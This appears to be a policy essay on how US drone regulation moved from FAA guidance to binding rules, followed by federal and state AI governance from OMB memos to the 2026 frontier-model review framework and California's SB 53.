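The FAA's first guidance specifically on drones was for government operators. A 2005 memorandum set out how FAA staff should evaluate a public agency's application to fly. EverySpec's *FAA General*, a catalogue of government documents, dates it to 16 September. The applicant had to show that the aircraft was airworthy and that a collision was extremely improbable. In most cases the pilot or an observer had to stay within a mile horizontally and 3,000 feet vertically of the aircraft. The FAA approved more than 50 applications in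 about two years.

The FAA revised this guidance often. Its archived page *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* lists a 2008 version, and the January 2013 notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013), lasted six months. The July 2013 version, under the same title, was due to be cancelled a year later. Staff needed these documents whenever they processed an application, which probably explains why the agency kept them current while it neglected the 1981 circular.

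The FAA's 2007 policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*, dealt with businesses. The agency wrote that "no person may operate" a drone in the national airspace "without specific authority". Public agencies got that authority from an approval of the kind described above, and hobbyists from the 1981 circular. Companies needed an airworthiness certificate, as for any other aircraft.

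In practice this barred commercial flight, even by a photographer who wanted to sell pictures taken from a drone. The FAA was issuing civil drones only experimental certificates, five so far, for purposes such as research and crew training, and the holders could not fly for payment. The notice was guidance, but the FAA presented it as a description of binding rules that already applied to every aircraft, which gave it much more weight than NHTSA's vehicle guidance has had.

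The FAA acknowledged that some operators had been flying commercially in reliance on the circular, and told them that it "specifically excludes" business use. The 1981 text does not mention business use. The operators' reading was reasonable, but the FAA rejected it in a notice and invited feedback only after issuing it.

Neither Huerta v. Pirker nor the Texas EquuSearch case settled whether the FAA could enforce the ban against a careful commercial pilot. The agency nevertheless kept repeating the policy, including in an order to air traffic staff that it reissued in 2015, according to AIN's *FAA Reissues Order on Drones* (2015).

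In the 2007 notice, the FAA also said it was studying a separate category for small, slow aircraft flown within the operator's sight. It thought this might lead to a document like the 1981 circular, but for non-recreational flights. The archived page with the 2008 guidance also includes an order setting up a rulemaking committee on small drones, so the agency had probably begun to consider a rule before Congress required one.

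### What Congress ordered in 2012

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act became law on 14 February 2012. Its drone provisions, which appear in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 658, FAA Reauthorization and Reform Act of 2012* (2012), combined rules, guidance and a ban on rules:

- **Section 332** required a plan to integrate civil drones into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. It also required a final rule on small drones, meaning those under 55 pounds, and an update to the 2007 policy.
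- **Section 333** told the Secretary of Transportation to decide within 180 days whether some drones could fly safely before the rule was ready, and whether they needed airworthiness certificates.
- **Section 334** required guidance, within 270 days, to speed up approvals for public agencies.
- **Section 336** prohibited the FAA from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met five conditions.

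The five conditions required a hobbyist to fly strictly for recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organisation, normally keep the aircraft to 55 pounds or less, give way to crewed aircraft, and notify any airport within five miles before flying. The FAA could still act against a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft.

Section 336 wrote the FAA's restraint towards hobbyists into law more than it did the agency's advice. Its five conditions omitted the circular's 400-foot limit and raised the distance for notifying an airport from three miles to five. The FAA did not correct the circular until September 2015, so until then a modeller who followed its airport advice exactly could fall outside the statute's protection.

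### Exemptions by the thousand

The FAA used section 333 to exempt companies one at a time from the airworthiness requirement and other rules written for crewed aircraft. It granted the first exemptions in September 2014, two years after the deadline for deciding whether any such flights were safe. According to Know Before You Fly, a safety education campaign for drone users, this process was the only way around those requirements for businesses until the small-drone rule took effect.

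At first each holder also needed a separate authorization before every flight. In March 2015 the FAA dropped that step for flights at or below 200 feet, outside restricted airspace and major cities, according to AIN's *FAA 'Interim Policy' Speeds UAS Flight Authorizations* (2015). A Bard College study counted 178 exemptions in April 2015, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined, and a backlog of several thousand petitions. Monthly approvals peaked at 419 in October, according to an industry analysis reported by Precision Farming Dealer. About 90 percent of the companies had fewer than ten employees and under $1 million in annual revenue.

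The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 exemptions. Most expired after two years, and in 2018 Congress replaced section 333 with a similar power.

Exemptions carried binding conditions, but the FAA had not confirmed that holders understood or followed them. This was the main criticism in the *FAA Oversight of UAS Final Report* (2016), by DOT's inspector general, as summarised by AIN (2016). The inspector general also found that the FAA had issued few fines, partly because it preferred education to enforcement. The FAA could not supervise thousands of small photography and surveying firms as closely as NHTSA can supervise one exempted robotaxi company, so it had good reason to want a general rule.

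### The 2014 interpretation of the hobby exception

Companies now had a route, however slow, so the line between business and hobby flying became important. The FAA drew it in June 2014 in *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014), an interpretive rule that took effect before the agency took public comments. The line depended on the purpose of the flight. A hobbyist could photograph a house for pleasure or check whether crops grown for enjoyment needed water, but an estate agent could not photograph a house for a listing, and a commercial farmer could not check crops. Free delivery did not count as a hobby if it came with a purchase.

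The FAA also interpreted "within visual line of sight" to exclude the use of goggles that show the view from the aircraft's camera, although at least one model-flying organisation allowed them. According to AIN's *FAA Claims Authority Over Unsafe Model Aircraft Flights* (2014), the FAA responded to the legal challenge in Pirker's case in the same interpretation by asserting that it could act against unsafe model flights.

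The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the flyers' national association, protested. In *View from HQ*, Mathewson (2014) told its members that the document was an interpretation and "not law", and that the FAA seemed to be creating new rules that conflicted with section 336. The FAA received more than 18,000 comments and told a court in June 2018, four years later, that it was still reviewing them.

The FAA never responded to the comments on its interpretation of section 336, the special rule for model aircraft. Congress repealed the section in October 2018, and in April 2019 the FAA withdrew the interpretation and said it would take no further action on the comments (*Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft; Withdrawal*, 2019). Because the interpretation was not a binding rule, the FAA could keep it in force for almost five years without replying to them.

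### The end of the 1981 circular

On 10 October 2014 the FAA cancelled the circular on the basis of an internal memo, which said that section 336 had superseded it. sUAS News' *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)* (2014) reproduces the memo. AVweb's *RC Model Rules Reinstated* reports that the cancellation was a mistake and that the circular was back in force by 14 October.

The FAA revised the circular in September 2015. Its notice of the change, *Advisory Circular 91-57 Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (2015), said only that parts of the old text were inconsistent with section 336. The new circular, *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (2015), still offered guidance on safe flying but was firmer in places. For example, it told modellers that they "must not operate" in the restricted zone around Washington, D.C., without specific authorization.

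John Taylor, a hobbyist who flew from his home in that area, challenged the new circular in court, arguing that it was a rule about model aircraft, which section 336 prohibited. The court did not rule on that argument because Taylor had filed more than two months after the 60-day statutory deadline for challenging an FAA order. He admitted that he had not known about the circular until the FAA publicised it. A hobbyist who does not read the Federal Register can easily hear of such a document only after the deadline to challenge it has passed.

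The 2016 edition of the FAA's *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* made small changes. It lasted until 31 May 2019, when the agency replaced it again after Congress repealed section 336.

### Registration and Taylor v. Huerta

Taylor had more success against a binding rule. In October 2015 the FAA asked for information on registering drones, and by mid-December it issued a registration rule. Owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with an identifying number. Those who did not register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists registered before the court ruled, according to *That Won't Fly*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye.

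The FAA defended the rule by citing an old statute that requires every aircraft to be registered. It had never applied that requirement to model aircraft, but it described this as enforcement discretion that it had decided to stop exercising. Kavanaugh (2017), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, rejected the argument. The rule created a new registration system, with fees and penalties, for people who previously had no obligation to deal with the FAA. It was plainly a rule about model aircraft, so section 336 prohibited it, and the court struck it down for hobbyists in May 2017.

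The ruling depended on section 336, in which Congress had written the FAA's hands-off approach to hobbyists into law, and not on how long the agency had left them alone. The 1981 circular could not protect hobbyists in the same way, and without section 336 the agency might well have been free to change course.

The protection lasted a few more months, until Congress restored the registration rule in the annual defence bill before the end of 2017. In this case a statute was easier to reverse than many guidance documents have been, because by then most people in Washington who cared about drones wanted hobbyists to register.

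### Part 107

The FAA rule that ended the commercial ban, known as Part 107, came out in June 2016 and took effect on 29 August. It initially let people with a remote pilot certificate fly drones under 55 pounds in daylight or twilight, within sight and subject to airspace limits. Businesses that met these conditions no longer needed individual exemptions. This was close to the category the FAA had said it was studying in 2007, but it took the form of a binding rule.

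Part 107 largely replaced the 2007 policy for small drones. Operators now needed "specific authority" mainly for flights outside the rule's limits. Modellers had to follow Part 107 unless they met the five conditions.

Taylor, again representing himself, also challenged Part 107. He argued that the FAA had always considered recreational models to be outside its authority, and that Congress had adopted that view in 2012. The FAA replied that it had only been exercising enforcement discretion. *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Garland, 2018), a D.C. Circuit decision, upheld the rule without deciding which account was correct. Section 333 gave the FAA power to set requirements for drones, and section 336 protected only models that met its conditions. This clear grant of authority from Congress made decades of ambiguous guidance irrelevant. NHTSA would have the same advantage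 if Congress passed one of the pending vehicle bills.

### Remote identification

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop standards for identifying drones in flight, and then to issue "regulations or guidance, as appropriate". The FAA chose regulations. Voluntary guidance would probably have been of little use, because the operators the police most want to identify are the least likely to volunteer. In 2018 Congress replaced section 336 with a much narrower exception, which made hobbyists subject to the same identification and registration rules as everyone else.

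The FAA proposed the Remote ID rule on 31 December 2019, received about 53,000 comments and published the final version on 15 January 2021. A drone that must be registered with the FAA must also broadcast its identification number, position and speed, and the position of its control station, so that anyone nearby with a suitable phone can read them. Owners can fit older drones with a module that broadcasts most of this information. Drones that cannot broadcast it may fly only in designated areas. Most operators had until September 2023 to comply.

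Tyler Brennan, who owned the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, sued. He argued that the requirement amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, and that the FAA had made procedural errors, such as relying on private communications and failing to answer comments adequately. *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), often called the RaceDayQuads case, upheld the rule. The court reasoned that people nearly always fly drones in public, so they cannot reasonably expect the location of a drone and its operator to stay private during a flight. It left open a later challenge by someone the police had tracked to a private place.

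The D.C. Circuit found that the FAA's year of public rulemaking met its procedural obligations. The agency had to answer objections in detail to finish the rule, and those answers helped it win in court.

### Flight beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 kept drones within the operator's sight, which rules out most long-distance delivery and pipeline inspection. Companies that want to fly further have needed waivers or other individual approvals. The FAA has also run test programmes, including a pilot from 2017 to 2020 described in its *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. In August 2026 it expanded a successor called BEYOND by up to eight participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026). Ten years after Part 107, companies flying beyond the operator's sight still need case-by-case permission, as all commercial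 operators did under section 333.

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight and another 16 months to finish it. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The most disputed provision would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to give way to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft near airports and heliports, in busier controlled airspace, and over the most densely populated areas.

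The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, wants to keep the present rules, which depend on which aircraft can manoeuvre more easily. It also wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every other aircraft, whatever equipment it carries. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026 and sent the final rule to OIRA for White House review on 10 July.

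The deadline for the final rule passed on 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported the next morning, in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the rule was still at OIRA five months after it arrived. OIRA's part of an average major rulemaking takes less time than that. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the drone industry's trade group, urged the administration to publish the rule, saying that operators "have built their plans around it". AUVSI also wants clear terms for moving existing waiver holders to the new system.

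Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, written for the think tank CSIS, expects the rule to matter most for emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics, if the FAA gets the safety design right. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* see the rule as only the starting point for flying at commercial scale. The FAA will probably have to issue much new guidance on how to comply, as it does for other aviation rules.

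### What forced the change

The simplest explanation is that Congress ordered the rules and set deadlines. The FAA missed nearly all of them:

| Task | Deadline | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some drones could fly early | August 2012 | First exemptions in September 2014 |
| Small-drone rule | August 2014, had the plan reached Congress on time | Part 107 in June 2016 |
| Remote identification | About mid-2018 | Final rule in January 2021 |
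| Proposed rule on flight beyond sight | September 2024 | Proposal in August 2025 |
| Final rule on flight beyond sight | 7 December 2026 | Not issued by 8 December 2026 |

The deadlines didn't control the timing, since Part 107 appeared more than four years after the statute, about the average GAO found for rules in general. But Congress's order to write a rule probably mattered, because the FAA had been considering a small-drone category since 2007 and had not proposed a rule by the time Congress acted. Congress has never given NHTSA a similar order for automated driving, and NHTSA's first attempt at a performance standard stalled after the advance notice. Companies can also cite a missed deadline, as AUVSI did in December 2026, and it may give them grounds for a lawsuit.

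Growth in use better explains the rules that hobbyists did not want. In 2012 Congress prohibited rules for model aircraft, but within seven years it had restored registration and removed most of the exception. Drones had become a mass-market product in the meantime. Owners had registered 865,505 of them by mid-2022, about 538,000 for recreation, and in 2019 the FAA was receiving an average of six reports a day of unauthorized flights. An agency can influence a few robotaxi companies through letters and meetings, but not half a million hobbyists. Growth in recreational use had less to do with the rule on flight beyond the pilot's sight, since the operators who need that rule are mostly companies that already deal with the FAA.

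Commercial drone flight was barred without permission, so a rule could only make things easier for most companies. I think this legal default explains why businesses asked for rules, and growth does not. AUVSI said that regulating by exemption was no substitute for final rules, and it later filed a brief defending Remote ID in court. Carmakers, by contrast, could already sell automated vehicles that met the existing standards, and their trade group told NHTSA that it preferred guidance.

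Hobbyists dealt with the same agency over much the same aircraft in the same years, but the FAA let them fly without permission. A rule could only leave them worse off, and in 2012 they lobbied for a ban on rules and got one. Whether a group could already fly without permission seems to explain whether it wanted rules, and growth in drone use seems to explain why Congress later stopped listening to the hobbyists. Part 108 fits this pattern. Drone companies that need waivers want the rule quickly, while private pilots, who can already fly without the equipment in question, are asking the FAA to reconsider.

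Drones are only one case, and the three causes operated together, so their relative weight is a matter of judgement. A ban on commercial flight might have lasted much longer if drones had remained expensive. Cortez expected that agencies would usually need an outside shock to move from guidance to rules. No single disaster preceded Part 107, although an order from Congress is arguably another kind of shock.

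Changes of president had little effect on these drone policies. The 2007 policy came from the Bush administration and lasted through most of the Obama years. Part 107 appeared seven months before President Trump first took office, and his administration defended it in court. The FAA published Remote ID five days before President Biden's inauguration. His administration delayed the rule's effective date by about five weeks, according to *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023), a case note from the University of North Dakota's law school, and then defended the rule in court. DOT's Comprehensive Plan for automated vehicles, published four days before Remote ID, did not last in practice.

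### Drone instruments and what became of them

Years in use run to December 2026 for instruments still in force.

| Instrument | Date | Fate | Years in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Circular 91-57 | June 1981 | Replaced by 91-57A, after a mistaken cancellation lasting four days | 34 |
| Interim guidance on approvals for public agencies | September 2005 | Replaced by a 2008 version and by two notices in 2013 | 2 to 3 |
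| Policy on unmanned aircraft | February 2007 | Overtaken by Part 107 for most small drones | 9 |
| Section 336 protection for hobbyists | February 2012 | Repealed by Congress in October 2018 | Over 6 |
| Interpretation of section 336 | June 2014 | Withdrawn in April 2019 | Almost 5 |
| Section 333 exemptions | From September 2014 | Mostly expired; Congress replaced section 333 in 2018 | 2 each, in most cases |
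| Advisory Circular 91-57A | September 2015 | Replaced by 91-57B in May 2019 | Under 4 |
| Registration rule | December 2015 | In force; void for hobbyists for part of 2017 | 11 |
| Part 107 | August 2016 | In force as binding law | 10 |
| Remote ID rule | January 2021 | In force as binding law | Almost 6 |
| Part 108 proposal | August 2025 | Final rule under White House review | None |

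## Artificial intelligence: federal guidance since 2020

Congress ordered the FAA to write drone rules, but it has given no agency a comparable order for AI. Federal officials have mostly relied on memos, frameworks and circulars. Some of these disappeared within days of a new president taking office. The one that has lasted best came from NIST, which has no power over AI developers.

### The memo that agencies ignored

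In November 2020, near the end of the first Trump administration, OMB issued memo M-21-06 on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI. It had published a draft in January and taken comments for two months. OMB listed ten principles and told agencies to consider whether they needed to regulate at all. It also suggested sector-specific guidance, pilot programmes and voluntary standards as alternatives to binding rules.

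Thierer (2020), in *OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance*, praised OMB's draft for its humility and flexibility but warned that informal documents are hard to track. Four agencies had issued security advice for driverless cars alone, so Thierer asked for a single government-wide database.

OMB's one concrete demand was that each agency with regulatory powers send it a plan by May 2021 and post the plan online. The plan had to list the statutes that let the agency regulate AI, the AI information it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), first released as a Stanford white paper in December 2022, looked for these plans at 41 agencies and found five. Some agencies may have sent OMB a plan without posting it, so the count could understate how many agencies sent one, although they were also supposed to post it.

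The same researchers checked whether agencies had implemented the requirements of a 2020 statute on AI in government and two executive orders. They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, so M-21-06 was an extreme case of a wider problem.

The plans were due four months after President Biden took office. Officials had little reason to hurry with work that the previous administration had requested, and nobody outside government could make them do it. The new administration could stop asking for the plans without cancelling the memo, so M-21-06 is best described as dormant.

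### Documents withdrawn in 2025

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its five principles covered safe and effective systems, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The office stated that the document was non-binding and not government policy, so the next administration had no legal effect to undo. The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, apparently without any notice of withdrawal. It remains available on the archived Biden White House site.

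On the same day, President Trump revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI, which had built on the Blueprint. The order required frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, to share safety test results with the government (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect such information regularly, but never finalized it. The department's voluntary testing of models before release, which began in 2024, outlasted the mandatory reporting.

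Binding law supported only some of the Blueprint's principles. Civil rights statutes still prohibit discrimination by software, and credit law still requires lenders to explain a refusal. But the United States has no general privacy statute and no general federal right to have a person review an automated decision, so the principles on privacy and human review had no general basis in federal law once the Blueprint was gone.

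The EEOC had published two documents on software that screens job applicants. In the first, from May 2022, it explained how such tools could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, for example by rejecting someone who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. In the second, from May 2023, it applied an old rule of thumb to algorithms under Title VII. Under that rule, a tool may be discriminating if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A program that advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has a ratio of one half, which is below that threshold. The commission added that an employer could be liable for a tool bought from a vendor.

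The EEOC removed both documents from its website in late January 2025, days after President Trump named a new acting chair. It could do so easily because the commissioners had never voted on them. The commissioners had voted to adopt the 2024 guidance on workplace harassment, and it lasted until a new majority voted to rescind it in January 2026.

Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act stayed in force. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to confirm that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the employer intended, and no agency can change that. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on effects alone, which probably matters more to employers than the missing guidance documents. Applicants can still sue, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let an age-discrimination case over Workday's screening software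 proceed on behalf of applicants across the country.

The CFPB's two circulars concerned lenders that use algorithms to refuse credit. In May 2022 the bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal even if its model is too complex to explain easily. In September 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's spending. The bureau withdrew both in May 2025, in a notice that cancelled 67 guidance documents.

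The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and Regulation B, a binding rule, requires them to state the specific principal reasons. The circulars followed this text closely, so a lender that stopped explaining its algorithm's refusals would be taking a real risk. Applicants have five years to sue, longer than a presidential term.

These withdrawals fit Mendelson's argument that strict guidance is less stable than lenient guidance, since the documents mostly set higher expectations for companies. The withdrawals changed the law very little. The people who lost most were probably job applicants, borrowers and small lenders, who are less likely to have a lawyer to interpret Regulation B for them.

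### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

In March 2024 OMB issued memo M-24-10 on the government's own use of AI, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Such memos bind agencies as instructions from the president's office, though outsiders cannot enforce them. In January 2025 President Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo, and in April OMB replaced it with M-25-21. Most of the older memo's requirements survived:

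| Item | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency names one within 60 days | Kept, with the same deadline |
| Governance board | Large agencies set one up under the deputy secretary | Kept |
| AI strategy | Large agencies publish one within a year | Kept, but due within 180 days |
| Compliance plan | Due within 180 days, then every two years until 2036 | Kept, on the same schedule |
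| Public inventory of AI uses | Yearly | Kept |
| Uses that need extra care | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | One category, "high-impact" AI |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Due by December 2024 | Kept, but due by April 2026 |
| Discrimination | Agencies test for it and reduce it | No separate duty, though the impact assessment covers civil rights |
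| People affected by a decision | Notice, an appeal and, where practicable, a way to opt out | Appeals kept; separate notice and opt-out dropped |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may grant them | Kept, with an added exemption for small pilots |

The Federation of American Scientists also finds the two memos similar, but argues that the newer one leaves more up to each agency, which makes consistent implementation harder. Two agencies could reasonably disagree about whether the same software is high-impact.

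OMB kept so much partly because it had limited freedom to drop the subject. A 2020 statute requires it to issue and update guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 statute requires the inventories. Agencies had also started to comply. They had published almost no plans under M-21-06, but by 2025 Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* could compare their published plans with OMB's template and examine whom they had appointed as chief AI officers.

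OMB has since added to the newer memo. According to the Atlantic Council, it issued M-26-04 in December 2025, setting procurement and transparency requirements for the language models that agencies use. The memo binds only agencies, but once an agency writes the requirements into a contract, the vendor is legally bound by them.

### The NIST framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told it to write, in January 2023. An organisation that uses the framework decides who is responsible for AI risks (govern), establishes what a system is for and whom it might harm (map), tests the system (measure), and chooses which risks to treat first (manage). In July 2024 NIST added a profile that applies these four functions to generative AI.

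Both documents remained in place in 2025, although the executive order that had requested the profile was revoked. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These edits would change some passages on staffing and parts of the generative AI profile, but not the framework's four functions.

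NIST seems to have been slow to finish the revision. The consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts last reviewed the sources for its *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) on 17 October 2026, and the guide still treats version 1.0 as current and voluntary. Companies that use the framework can therefore expect changes, but probably not to its basic method.

The same manual shows how the framework spreads without legal force. No financial regulator has adopted it as a rule, but banks can use it to organise the testing and record-keeping that their supervisors already expect. Those expectations are also set out in guidance. The Federal Reserve's guidance on the models banks use, SR 11-7, lasted 15 years, from 2011 until SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026. Regular bank examinations supported SR 11-7, whereas NIST does not examine AI developers.

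### How states made the framework a legal defence

Several states have written NIST's AI framework into law, mostly as a way for companies to limit their liability, whereas NHTSA urged states not to write its vehicle guidance into law.

Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The act prohibits AI systems built for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The act also protects companies that find a violation in other ways, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

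Colorado's 2024 act went further, requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. As enacted, it gave a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or an equivalent. Businesses that used covered systems also had to consider the framework, or a comparable standard, when designing their risk programmes. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, before any company could use the defence, so companies relying on it had to follow changes in state law as well as in NIST's framework.

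These laws give a federal document legal consequences that its authors did not plan. Both laws refer to its latest version, so NIST could change what counts as a defence in Texas without notice and comment or any vote there. The framework is also poorly suited to this use because NIST wrote it as a set of outcomes for organisations to adapt and does not certify anyone. A court would therefore have to decide what substantial compliance means, and a company would probably need detailed records showing why it chose some practices and rejected others.

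Federal officials may yet weaken these laws. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes a December 2025 executive order on the preemption of state AI laws, but an order alone cannot override a state statute. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child protection and consumer fraud. If Congress displaced the Texas and Colorado laws, NIST's framework would become purely advisory again in those states.

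### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to other trusted partners. If those partners then had it for a month before the public launch, the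 government could get access two months before the public.

The order states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had to disable the models for every customer to comply. It understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. After reviewing a demonstration, Anthropic considered the technique narrow because other public models could find the same software flaws. The order came even though the company had worked with the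 government to test those safeguards in the weeks before launch.

The controls were brief. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again in late June, and then relaxed the controls. Anthropic restored Fable by 1 July. It promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, and to assign research teams to the work.

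OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, saying it did so at the government's request. Officials cleared a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. All of this happened before the voluntary framework existed.

### A framework without a public text

The administration finished the framework around the deadline and briefed a handful of companies on 4 August, but has not published the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open ones. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Fortune (2026) reported that "national-security risk" was also not clearly defined, and that companies should submit models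 as close to launch-ready as possible. Smaller labs feared that customers would come to prefer models the government had reviewed.

In September Axios reported that even the companies involved were working from memory of the text, and that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked in August for records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, and then sued. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's case. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Its index lists a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for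 Covered Models". The government cited the exemptions for classified material, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

Most guidance at least lets companies know what an agency expects. A company that was not at the briefing cannot follow this framework or plan around it, and Semafor reported industry concern that such firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Secrecy also reduces companies' legal protection. Agencies normally have to publish their general policies, and cannot penalise someone under a policy they should have published unless that person actually knew of it. But the briefed companies did know of this one, and properly classified material is exempt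 from the duty to publish.

### Whether the result is licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an October article in Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had set out the reasoning in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No single step created a licensing regime, but together the steps gave the administration control over the standards a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public can use it. The export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's limited release two weeks later suggests that it understood this.

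Critics with very different politics reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme involuntary preapproval in practice. Thierer, who had praised OMB's approach in 2020, told Semafor the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had.

Calling this "licensing" overstates the evidence. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is itself illegal, and the executive order creates no such offence. The administration imposed the export controls under a separate law on foreign access, and only on one company, with which it was already in dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute explains the controls better than fear of the model does. If so, they are weaker evidence of how the government would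 treat other developers. Conner also accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos.

There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that developers have strong reasons to treat the reviews as compulsory. Anthropic lost two weeks of sales of its best models and then offered more cooperation, and OpenAI changed a launch on request. The reviews therefore work much like the agency threats that Wu defended, except that their terms are secret, so most of the industry has little idea of what to do. The clearest test would come if a developer declined the review and released a covered model anyway.

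A company would also struggle to challenge the arrangement in court. A developer could argue, as in Appalachian Power, that officials treat the guidance as binding, but the order expressly creates no enforceable rights. Export controls, the government's most coercive step, are the hardest to contest because the statute behind most Commerce controls exempts them from the APA's procedures and from judicial review under that act.

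How long the framework lasts will depend on the president, who can revoke the order at any time, though the export powers would remain available to a successor. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* presents the order as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. Anthropic has said it supports a power to block unsafe releases if Congress creates it through a fair and transparent process. Tech Policy Press describes two bills that would make parts of the system binding if passed. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

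### California and New York

Two states have gone further than the federal government by making some voluntary practices compulsory. Several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and test results for new models, partly because they had pledged to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, made much of this a legal requirement from 1 January 2026.

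SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain how it draws on national and international standards. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

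The act leaves most safety choices to developers. It does not require them to reach a given level of safety or to let the state test their models. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison with the European Union's AI Act that found several gaps in incident reporting. For example, developers need not report near misses, and there is no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

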